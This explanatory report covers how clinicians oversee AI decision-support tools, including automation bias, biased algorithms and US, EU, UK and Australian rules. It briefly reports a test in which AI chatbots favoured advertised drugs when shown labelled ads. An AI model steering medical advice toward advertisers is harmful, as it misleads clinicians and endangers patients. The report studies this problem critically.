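# How clinicians should oversee AI decision-support tools and detect biased recommendations

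## Clinical decision-support AI and the clinician's role in checking it

Clinical decision-support tools are computer programs that give a clinician information about a particular patient, such as a risk score or a suggested treatment, and leave the decision to the clinician. Developers have worked on them since the 1970s, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026), but for much of that time the programs fitted badly into hospital work. Electronic patient records changed this by letting the programs draw directly on the data that staff enter. Older programs followed rules that experts wrote, but many newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to apply patterns learned from large numbers of past cases.

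AI decision-support tools make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is to require a clinician to review an output before it affects care. Regulators and engineers call this arrangement "clinician in the loop". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such a review (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026). *Clinician in the loop*, their critical analysis for The BMJ, begins with an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. Rejecting it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and if the software is right, the cancer goes untreated for longer and the doctor is liable for the delay. The review protects patients only so far as clinicians can tell a wrong output from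 a right one in the time they have.

### Three kinds of tool

Risk scores are built into the electronic record and update automatically. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US records company Epic Systems, estimates the chance that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Its second version was running in 731 hospitals in August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested that version at four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 20 would have triggered an alert at Michigan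 but not at Emory. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis.

Image readers analyse scans and X-rays. ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, for example, scores mammograms from 1 to 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes how MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, used it to sort examinations by risk and to support radiologists' decisions as they read. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10 and one read each of the others, whereas standard practice is two for every examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of clinicians working with AI, reports that the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. It also reports 44% less reading work and no increase in interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds.

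The work is saved by reducing human checking, though, and the software's own score determines which patients get less of it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) found that an older and a newer version each gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under the trial's rule, the other roughly 55% would have gone to a single reader. Some of those tumours may not have been visible to anyone at the time.

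Large language models, such as ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language. US doctors have very quickly adopted OpenEvidence, a service of this kind for clinicians. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports on the questions that 950,000 US clinicians asked it. Just over half concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty. A cardiologist who asks about a skin disease has less knowledge with which to check the answer. Some users also do much more than look things up. In 2026, the New York Times described Ben Long, a Mississippi doctor and self-described AI sceptic who started with factual questions and now regards the app as "a consultant, a thought partner".

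### The form the advice takes

The same estimate can reach a clinician in several forms, and the form affects how much else the clinician considers. In an invented example, Ruth Hale, 64, comes to an emergency department breathless and coughing, with a slight fever, two weeks after a knee replacement. She has a blood clot in her lung (a pulmonary embolism), which can look a lot like pneumonia.

If the software displays only "pneumonia, start antibiotics", the doctor's question narrows from "what is wrong with this woman?" to "could this be pneumonia?", and the answer is yes. A ranked list of pneumonia, heart failure, asthma and pulmonary embolism at least includes the embolism, but a hurried doctor may not read as far as fourth place. The doctor still has to think of any diagnosis missing from the list. A list is not always safer, however. The FDA used to expect software to offer several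 options if it was to stay outside the agency's device rules. The law firm Frier Levitt recalls the complaint that this forced developers to include artificial choices where guidelines pointed to one best option. The agency's 2026 guidance accepts a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate.

A risk score does not give a diagnosis. Ruth Hale's score for getting worse overnight might be 22 out of 100, and either the doctor or whoever set the threshold has to decide what action that calls for. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, warn that "high risk" can become "not a candidate" for surgery without anyone making that decision. A predicted 20% risk of dying in an operation is not a reason to refuse surgery until someone has compared that risk with the risk of not operating and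 asked what the patient wants.

Alerts affect what clinicians look for. A sepsis alert for Ruth Hale prompts the team to look for an infection, but if no alert fires, the team has no such prompt and can easily assume she is fine. Accepting an alert can also take less work than rejecting it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated prescribing system in which users who got a warning could either drop the drug or keep it and give a reason.

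A default is the strongest form of decision support because it is preselected or takes effect automatically, and it stands unless the clinician changes it. If the hospital's standard admission orders for breathless patients have antibiotics preselected, Ruth Hale will get them without anyone having judged whether she has pneumonia.

Leivaditis and colleagues use this kind of narrowing to separate decision support from what they call effective decision influence. A tool has effective decision influence once its output materially shapes which options clinicians consider, how those options rank, or which patients count as eligible for a treatment. In their view, a tool's formally advisory status makes little difference if clinicians routinely defer to it or the hospital makes it hard to deviate.

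### Errors in following and rejecting advice

The single recommendation, pneumonia, is wrong. Without it, the doctor would have asked about recent operations and looked at Ruth Hale's legs, one of which is swollen, a common sign of a clot. With an answer already on the screen, she does neither. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Lyell and colleagues quote an older definition that describes the automated cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

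A doctor who follows the tool's wrong advice by prescribing the antibiotics and skipping the lung scan makes a commission error. An omission error occurs when the doctor fails to do something because the tool did not prompt it. For example, suppose Ruth Hale is allergic to penicillin, but the allergy is mentioned only in an old letter that the software does not process. No warning appears, and the doctor signs the prescription without asking her about allergies.

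Lyell and colleagues measured both errors in 120 Australian medical students, who prescribed for invented patients on the simulated system. Each case contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The students missed it in 49% of cases without alerts and 8% with correct alerts. When the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one, they missed the danger in 78% of cases and dropped the safe drug in 64%, compared with 7% without alerts. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. The participants were students using a simple alert system almost a decade ago, but Sánchez reviews later experiments with qualified doctors, one involving a language model, in which the effects were in the same direction.

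Suppose Ruth Hale's doctor does think again. She examines the leg and sees the swelling, but attributes it to the knee operation because she is fitting her findings to pneumonia. This is anchoring, being pulled towards the first answer one sees even after thinking again. She did search for more evidence, and her notes would show a careful examination. Lyell and colleagues mention a related result from research on other automated systems, that some people follow wrong advice even after viewing all the information that contradicts it. The anchor can also be the clinician's own first diagnosis. A doctor who had settled on pneumonia before the software suggested a clot might explain away good advice in the same way.

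If she instead orders the scan, her decision to go against the tool's recommendation is called an override. Overrides are not good in themselves. The next morning, the software correctly recommends a lower dose of blood thinner because Ruth Hale's kidneys are working poorly. A doctor who rejects this recommendation because of the previous day's mistake puts Hale at risk of a serious bleed.

The goal is for clinicians to rely on the tool appropriately, following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. It also notes that people who accept everything from an accurate system will get good results while merely complying. So neither good results nor a seemingly reasonable number of overrides is enough to establish appropriate reliance.

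In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. They therefore responded appropriately in about 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by accepting every suggestion. Changing how the screen presented the advice made participants more willing to accept it, but no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In one version they accepted 77% of the correct advice, up from 68% in another, but the share of incorrect advice they caught fell from 44% to 35%.

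### Scattered errors and systematic bias

An AI tool's errors may be scattered, too high for one patient and too low for the next, or they may show systematic bias, erring in the same direction across many cases, for example against a patient group or towards a product. Scattered errors will often conflict with something the clinician can see, such as a swollen leg. Systematic bias may not conflict with anything visible, because each output looks reasonable by itself and the error appears only in the total. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge a model's performance across a population. Sánchez makes this point about the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals used routinely before an outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes.

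Unrepresentative data is one source of systematic bias. Epic trains its models on records from a small number of hospitals, according to the review of its tools, and customers can use the models unchanged or adjust them to local patients first. If the training records include few patients of some kind, the model has little data from which to learn how illness looks in them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) warned that a usually reliable system may not fail safely when a patient is unlike those in its training data, and may keep producing a confident "low risk" that a busy clinician does not question. Even with local adjustment at every site, Wong and colleagues found that the newer sepsis model's ability to separate patients with and without sepsis ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 between health systems, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This shows how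 much a tool's performance can depend on where it is used, though it doesn't prove bias against any group of patients.

A model may also accurately predict the wrong thing. Developers often cannot measure the outcome they care about, so they train the model to predict a proxy that is easier to measure. The standard example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that the algorithm predicted health care costs as a proxy for illness. But because Black patients have worse access to care, the US spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

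According to a summary by the US health care foundation NIHCM, Black patients at the score that triggered automatic enrolment had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, while white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Having the model also predict chronic illnesses cut the bias by 84%. The 46.5% and 84% figures come from the researchers' modelling, not from a corrected program in use. Writing seven years later, Sánchez still bases the case against proxies on this one audit, and adds that the algorithm was accurate at the task its developers had set. The flaw was in the choice of target, which no doctor could see by looking at a score.

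A tool's funding can also bias its recommendations. OpenEvidence is free to doctors and gets part of its income from pharmaceutical advertising (Gizmodo, *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, 2026). *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 AI models in which a clearly labelled advertisement made them choose the advertised drug more often. Neither fact shows that OpenEvidence's answers favour its advertisers. An insurer or hospital that pays for a tool also has interests, which may instead favour cheaper treatment or earlier discharge.

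The way software presents options can bias prescribing even when every option is medically sound. Suppose Ruth Hale could take either of two blood thinners, equally good for her, and the hospital's software always lists the same one first with its box already ticked. Her doctor accepts the default. That prescription is defensible, but if doctors keep making the same choice, after a year the hospital will have given nearly all such patients one company's drug without any doctor having made a mistake.

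## What regulators and professional bodies ask clinicians to do

Most official documents that rely on clinicians to catch an AI tool's mistakes are written for other readers. Device regulators write for the companies that develop the software, and EU law adds duties for the hospitals that use it. Clinicians get most of their instructions from professional regulators, usually as a few general sentences about judgement and responsibility.

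### The FDA's four criteria

The main US document is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency issued it on 6 January to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It helps developers work out whether their software counts as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Congress drew that line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

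1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as heart-tracing leads.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
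4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

In many cases, the type of input data determines whether software is regulated as a device. A mammogram reader such as Transpara analyses images, so it is a device however clearly its developer explains it. The FDA also treats repeated measurements as a pattern, so a program that uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor is regulated as a device, while one that uses a single blood glucose result can fall outside device regulation.

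Software that meets the third criterion may influence the clinician's decision but not replace or direct their judgement. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat qualifies.

Ruth Hale, the invented patient whose lung clot looks like pneumonia, could easily encounter both software that counts as a device and software that doesn't. Going by the FDA's examples, a guideline-based list of tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms is not a device, and neither is a warning that a drug conflicts with a recorded allergy, provided the doctor can review the basis for each. A program that analysed her chest X-ray would be a device, as would one that used hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to alert staff that she was getting worse.

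Independent review is the criterion that gives the clinician a role. When software meets it and the other three criteria, the FDA does not regulate the software as a device, and the law relies instead on a clinician who can see and judge the reasons for a recommendation. If the clinician cannot realistically do that, the software is a device under the FDA's authority, although the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk devices.

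### What "independently review the basis" requires a tool to show

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the tool's purpose, intended users and intended patients. Clinicians should also be able to find out what information the tool needs, how to obtain it and what quality the data must be. The developer should describe in plain language the general method (such as statistical modelling or machine learning), the data used to develop the tool and the results of the clinical studies that tested it. Clinicians can then judge whether the data represent patients like their own, and whether the tool is untested or unreliable in some groups.

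The output for each patient should come with the relevant facts about that patient and identify any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The FDA asks developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid information overload. A developer can't avoid explaining an algorithm by calling it complex or proprietary.

These disclosures could help Ruth Hale's doctor. If the software listed symptoms, temperature and blood results as its inputs, the doctor might notice that recent operations were missing and ask Hale about them. The doctor would still have to read the list and think about what it left out.

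However, developers can put the tool's purpose, its inputs and the description of its algorithm in the labelling instead of on the screen. Only the patient-specific information has to come with the output. A doctor could therefore use a tool that follows all of these recommendations for months without opening the document that describes whose records were used to build it.

The FDA's examples show how much detail it expects software to provide. Two of the examples are programs that rank drugs by searching a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The depression program is a device because it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. The cancer program does both and also summarises the strength of each study, so it is not a device.

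A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram also fails, although its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. Users can't tell which items in the record it considers, how those cases break down by breast density or ethnicity, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

These rules concern what a clinician could check, and the statutory test depends on what the developer intends clinicians to do. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to run usability tests, but it does not generally ask them to show that clinicians read the information or use it to catch errors. The four criteria are law, but the FDA's recommendations are not binding, and a developer may meet the criteria in another way.

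### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA warns that automation bias can lead to errors of both commission and omission, and argues that the bias increases in urgent situations because users don't have time to consider other information. In 2022 the agency made this argument under its third criterion, as a reason to doubt that urgent software was merely supporting a decision. It now makes the argument under the fourth criterion, which requires that clinicians be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this test because clinicians are unlikely to have time for that review.

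The move to the fourth criterion took two versions of the guidance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the 6 January text, places automation bias under the fourth criterion but time-critical decisions under both the third and fourth. The 29 January version deleted a reference to time-critical decisions from the pages on the third criterion, according to the revision note in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document. Traces of the old arrangement remain in the examples, such as an alarm for stroke or sepsis that "does not meet Criterion 3 or 4".

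In practice, little has changed for developers. Covington, another law firm, concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency's overall approach to time-critical software is the same as before, and that the FDA has still not made clear which decisions count as time-critical. The guidance does give examples. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA intends to oversee.

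Cooley objects that doctors make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. That paper alone is weak support, but the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues also supports the FDA's concern. The experiment does not support the FDA's claim that urgency makes the bias worse.

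Even if a sepsis alert is classified as a device, the hospital will still expect the staff who receive it to judge each alert. The guidance does not advise them on how to do so in the minutes available.

The guidance does not address language models separately. Covington lists AI among the subjects it leaves out, and the FDA's recommendations mention AI only as one of several methods a developer might describe. The agency's examples have defined inputs and a defined task. A doctor can ask a language model about almost anything, so it is harder to tell what its developer would have to disclose about the basis for each answer.

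### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing "high-risk" AI systems between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the organisation that uses the system, which it calls the deployer. A hospital is a deployer, and a doctor who runs their own practice can be one too. In *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect most clinical AI tools to be classed as high-risk.

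The developer's duties are on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
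- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

Article 14 requires the developer to make these things possible, but it does not oblige any clinician to do them. For example, Ruth Hale's doctor must be able to reject "pneumonia", but the article does not require her to examine the leg before accepting it.

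The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, describes the Act's awareness requirement as novel and examines how hard it would be to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can display a warning about over-reliance but cannot control how many patients a doctor must see.

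According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers such as hospitals must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them in that role. Authority matters as much as training, because a junior doctor who spots an error is a weak safeguard if only a consultant can override the tool. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose.

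Once the tool is running, the hospital must monitor it. If the hospital has reason to think that using the tool as instructed could present a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately, first to the developer. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Breaching the duties for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt and colleagues. But the Act leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources, and Article 26 sets no minimum time for reviewing an output.

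### When the EU duties apply

None of these oversight duties applies to AI medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Older guides can give an earlier deadline. For example, Dennstädt and colleagues wrote in June that hospitals had until August 2026. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's separate high-risk list, which includes emergency patient triage.

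Many existing tools may be exempt for longer. The duties will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. The exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, whose developers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. Outside that exception, a hospital could keep using an unchanged tool bought in 2027 without either article ever applying to it.

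A related duty, already in force, requires developers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with these systems. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but under the softer July regulation, they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A hospital can therefore meet the duty by offering training, even if some of its doctors still do not understand the tools they supervise.

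The oversight duties may also change before 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit some of the Act's requirements. It could limit Article 14 this way, but not Article 26.

A separate reform of device law would go much further. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the Commission's proposal would move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply unless the Commission specifically extends them to devices. As the Act now stands, Articles 14 and 26 would then no longer apply to medical devices. The industry had sought a similar result in the negotiations over the July regulation. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complains that medical devices were denied the exemption that industrial AI won.

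The European Parliament's health committee has approved the Commission's proposal largely unchanged, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states would also have to agree. Until that is settled, a hospital preparing for August 2028 can't be sure the duties will still apply.

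### The WHO and US professional bodies

In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, AI systems that can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance makes more than 40 non-binding recommendations to governments, developers and healthcare providers. The WHO warns that health professionals may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or improperly leave difficult choices to the model. It wants governments to require independent audits of models in large-scale use, with published results broken down by user characteristics such as age, race or disability.

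In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health-system group, published voluntary guidance for healthcare organisations. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Most of this work falls to the hospital. A doctor might report a strange recommendation, but the organisation has to collect such reports and look for a pattern. The two bodies said detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification programme would follow.

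The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a society for specialists in health information, is more explicit about the limits of individual review. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* argue that "clinician checks output" is not enough, because a clinician has limited information in any one interaction. They divide human involvement into four "loops":

- In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to create and refine the tool.
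- The clinical loop covers who receives an output, how it appears, and whether clinicians accept, change or override it.
- The governance loop covers who approves a tool, for which setting and on what evidence.
- In the learning loop, someone monitors accuracy and fairness, manages updates and takes responsibility when the model changes.

AMIA also lists minimum conditions for proper oversight. Developers should disclose the source and characteristics of the training data and the tool's intended use, limitations and risks. AMIA suggests standards similar to drug labelling, with indications and contraindications. Ruth Hale's doctor could learn from such a label that nobody had tested the pneumonia tool on patients who had recently had surgery. The tool also needs clinical validation and continued monitoring, and people must review its explanations and documentation instead of leaving that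 entirely to a second AI.

AMIA wants more human oversight where the potential for harm is greater. It is particularly concerned about tools that keep learning after installation, because their performance can drift and biases can emerge or worsen. A doctor who found such a tool reliable therefore has less reason to trust it months later. AMIA would also like consistent federal rules instead of differing state laws. These proposals are not currently binding.

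The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, takes a similar position on risk. Its principles on "augmented intelligence", its preferred name for AI, call for defined points at which a qualified person intervenes in decisions that AI influences. The greater the potential harm, the earlier in the patient's care a physician should apply their own judgement. In June 2025 the association added that clinical AI tools should be explainable and come with safety and efficacy data, and that an independent third party, not the developer, should decide whether a tool is explainable. The AMA also argues that an organisation that requires doctors to use a tool, and so prevents them from reducing its risks, should carry the liability. The AMA cannot impose these positions on developers or hospitals.

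### UK and Australian guidance

Professional regulators in the UK and Australia can hold individual clinicians to their standards. The General Medical Council (GMC) registers UK doctors and can restrict or remove a doctor's right to practise. Its general standards, *Good medical practice* (2024), also apply when doctors use AI. Doctors must work within the limits of their competence and report incidents involving medical devices that could endanger patients. They also remain responsible for their decisions, including when they accept a wrong recommendation from the software.

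NHS England's clinical safety standards put duties on organisations. One covers manufacturers of health software, and another covers the organisations that install it. Both are mandatory in England and require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and to keep a log of hazards and the measures that control them. For a diagnostic tool, an obvious hazard to record is that a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion. If the only control listed is that the doctor will check the tool's suggestions, the safety officer has good reason to ask how the doctor will do this.

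The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, including software. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to it, and clinicians can report problems through its Yellow Card scheme.

The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) gives individual clinicians the most direct advice. Its 2024 guidance explains how existing professional obligations apply to AI. Practitioners must apply human judgement to any output, even if Australia's device regulator has approved the tool. Before using a tool, they should at least read the product information on what it is for, how and on which populations the developer trained and tested it, and where they should not use it. The practitioner or their organisation should also test that the tool is fit for purpose.

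The table compares what each body asks for at different stages.

| Source | Force and main audience | Before use | At the point of care | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Recommendations to developers; the four criteria are law | Describe purpose, inputs, method, data and test results | Show patient-specific information and gaps in the data | Keep drug information up to date |
| AI Act, Article 14 and Article 26 | Binding on developers and deployers, for medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Design for oversight; assign competent staff with authority | Enable staff to interpret and override outputs | Monitor, suspend if risky, report incidents, keep logs |
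| WHO | Advice to governments, developers and healthcare providers | Involve clinicians and patients in design | Beware of automation bias | Audit independently and publish results by group |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Voluntary, for healthcare organisations | Set up governance, assess risk and bias, train staff | Be open with patients about AI | Monitor quality and report safety events |
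| AMIA | Proposals, mainly to policymakers | Disclose data and limits; validate the tool | Put a suitable expert in charge | Monitor accuracy, bias and drift |
| AMA | Association policy | Provide safety data; have a third party judge explainability | Intervene at defined points, earlier if harm is likelier | Assign liability to those who mandate a tool |
| GMC | Binding standards for UK doctors | Work within one's competence | Take responsibility for the decision | Report device incidents |
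| NHS England | Binding on manufacturers and health organisations in England | Appoint a safety officer and identify hazards | Apply the agreed controls | Keep the hazard log current |
| MHRA | Binding on device manufacturers | Meet device rules | No specific checking procedure | Report serious incidents |
| Ahpra | Guidance on binding duties of Australian practitioners | Read the product information; confirm the tool is fit for purpose | Apply human judgement to every output | Remain accountable for the care |

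### How far the guidance explains checking

The FDA writes for developers, but its recommended disclosures come closest to a checklist for clinicians. A doctor could turn them into questions about any tool. Was it designed for patients like this one? What information did it use, and was any missing? Did the studies include similar patients, and how well did it perform for them? Ahpra's list of product information includes much of the same content.

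These questions help a doctor decide how far to trust a tool in general, and sometimes reveal why it might be wrong about a particular patient. They are less useful when the patient is typical and the data are complete, but the tool is still wrong. Neither the FDA guidance nor the two AI Act articles specify how a doctor should apply her judgement, such as whether Ruth Hale's doctor should make her own diagnosis before looking at the software's, how many alternatives she should consider, or how much contrary evidence would justify an override.

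## How the rules treat bias, commercial influence and the order of options

A doctor who sees one recommendation at a time can't easily notice a systematic bias, so a lot depends on rules that bind the software company or the hospital. Two cases help test those rules: the cost-predicting algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues found to be biased against Black patients, and Ruth Hale's choice between two equally good blood thinners, where the software always puts the same company's drug first. US law has a rule aimed at the kind of bias found in the algorithm, but the rules mostly don't cover the blood thinner case.

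### The US nondiscrimination rule

Section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". It binds organisations and people who receive funding from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which takes in most hospitals and many insurers and doctors' practices. A company that merely sells them software has no duty under it. The government's online text, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2026), gives those it binds three duties:

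- They must not use the tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- They must make "reasonable efforts", on an ongoing basis, to identify the tools they use whose inputs measure any of those characteristics.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that its use leads to discrimination.

The ban took effect on 5 July 2024, and the deadline for the other two duties was 1 May 2025. All three were in force in July 2026. In October, HHS cited the rule as a reason for dropping a different safeguard.

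The rule reaches much further than the FDA's device rules because it applies to any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, including a paper chart. According to the law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, it covers tools that assess health, recommend care or determine eligibility, but not those for scheduling or staffing. The definition is limited to tools used by a funded organisation or person, so it is less clear what a hospital must do about an app that a doctor opens on her own phone.

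Section 92.210 would have required a hospital to identify the cost algorithm because it used age and sex, even though its developer had left out race. The hospital would also have had to identify nearly every other clinical tool, since few ignore a patient's age. But a search for sensitive inputs would have pointed the hospital to age and sex, while the bias against Black patients came from predicting cost. Finding that bias required comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. The ban on discrimination applies whatever the inputs are, but nothing in section 92.210 requires a hospital to make that comparison.

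The regulation doesn't define "reasonable efforts" either. A large health system with its own statisticians could do the comparison in-house, but a two-doctor practice could hardly be expected to. If the HHS Office for Civil Rights finds discrimination, it can order the organisation to correct it, and the government can eventually cut off funding. These powers give hospitals a reason to look for bias, but the office usually gets involved only after someone suspects it.

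The rule does not cover some biases. A tool that works badly for rural or uninsured patients may not disadvantage any group the rule protects. Ruth Hale's software steers every patient to the same company's drug, so it does not discriminate between patients.

### Disclosure rules for record systems

Since January 2025, a second US rule has required developers of certified electronic record systems to disclose facts about the predictive tools they supply. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the certification. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified systems to take part in some Medicare programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors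 use certified systems.

The rule lists 31 "source attributes", which the industry calls a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI, they include who built and paid for the tool, the patients it is meant for, its known risks, its training data, its performance and how the developer will monitor it. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT association, says the developer must also disclose whether the tool uses demographic data or information about patients' social circumstances. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) also lists validation results for demographic groups, where a fairness problem would be most likely to show.

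These facts could have helped a hospital committee assess the cost algorithm. If the card for a tool meant to find the sickest patients had said "predicts health care costs," the committee would have had reason to ask whether cost was a good measure of sickness. For Ruth Hale's blood thinner, the useful entry would be the funding source, although it identifies who paid for the tool, not who paid for first place on its list.

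The rule has always had large gaps. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains that it applies only to tools that come as part of a certified system. The rule probably covers language models on the same condition, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, so it would not cover a service such as OpenEvidence that a doctor uses separately. Developers also decide whether their own products count as predictive, and ONC's guide to the rule, *Decision support interventions*, confirms that the agency does not assess this.

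ONC has now decided to scrap the requirement. Its final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026 and removes both the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives 28 December 2026 as its main effective date. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC had proposed cutting 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but cut 14 in the final version. ONC still went ahead with removing the model cards, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the change opposed it.

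ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, but most of what the rule removes is unrelated to AI.

The agency is probably right about clinicians, because a doctor with a breathless patient won't read 31 facts about a risk score. Some commenters replied that the cards were for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, and this seems the better argument. Those staff have time to read a card before the tool goes live and can later compare the developer's figures with the hospital's own.

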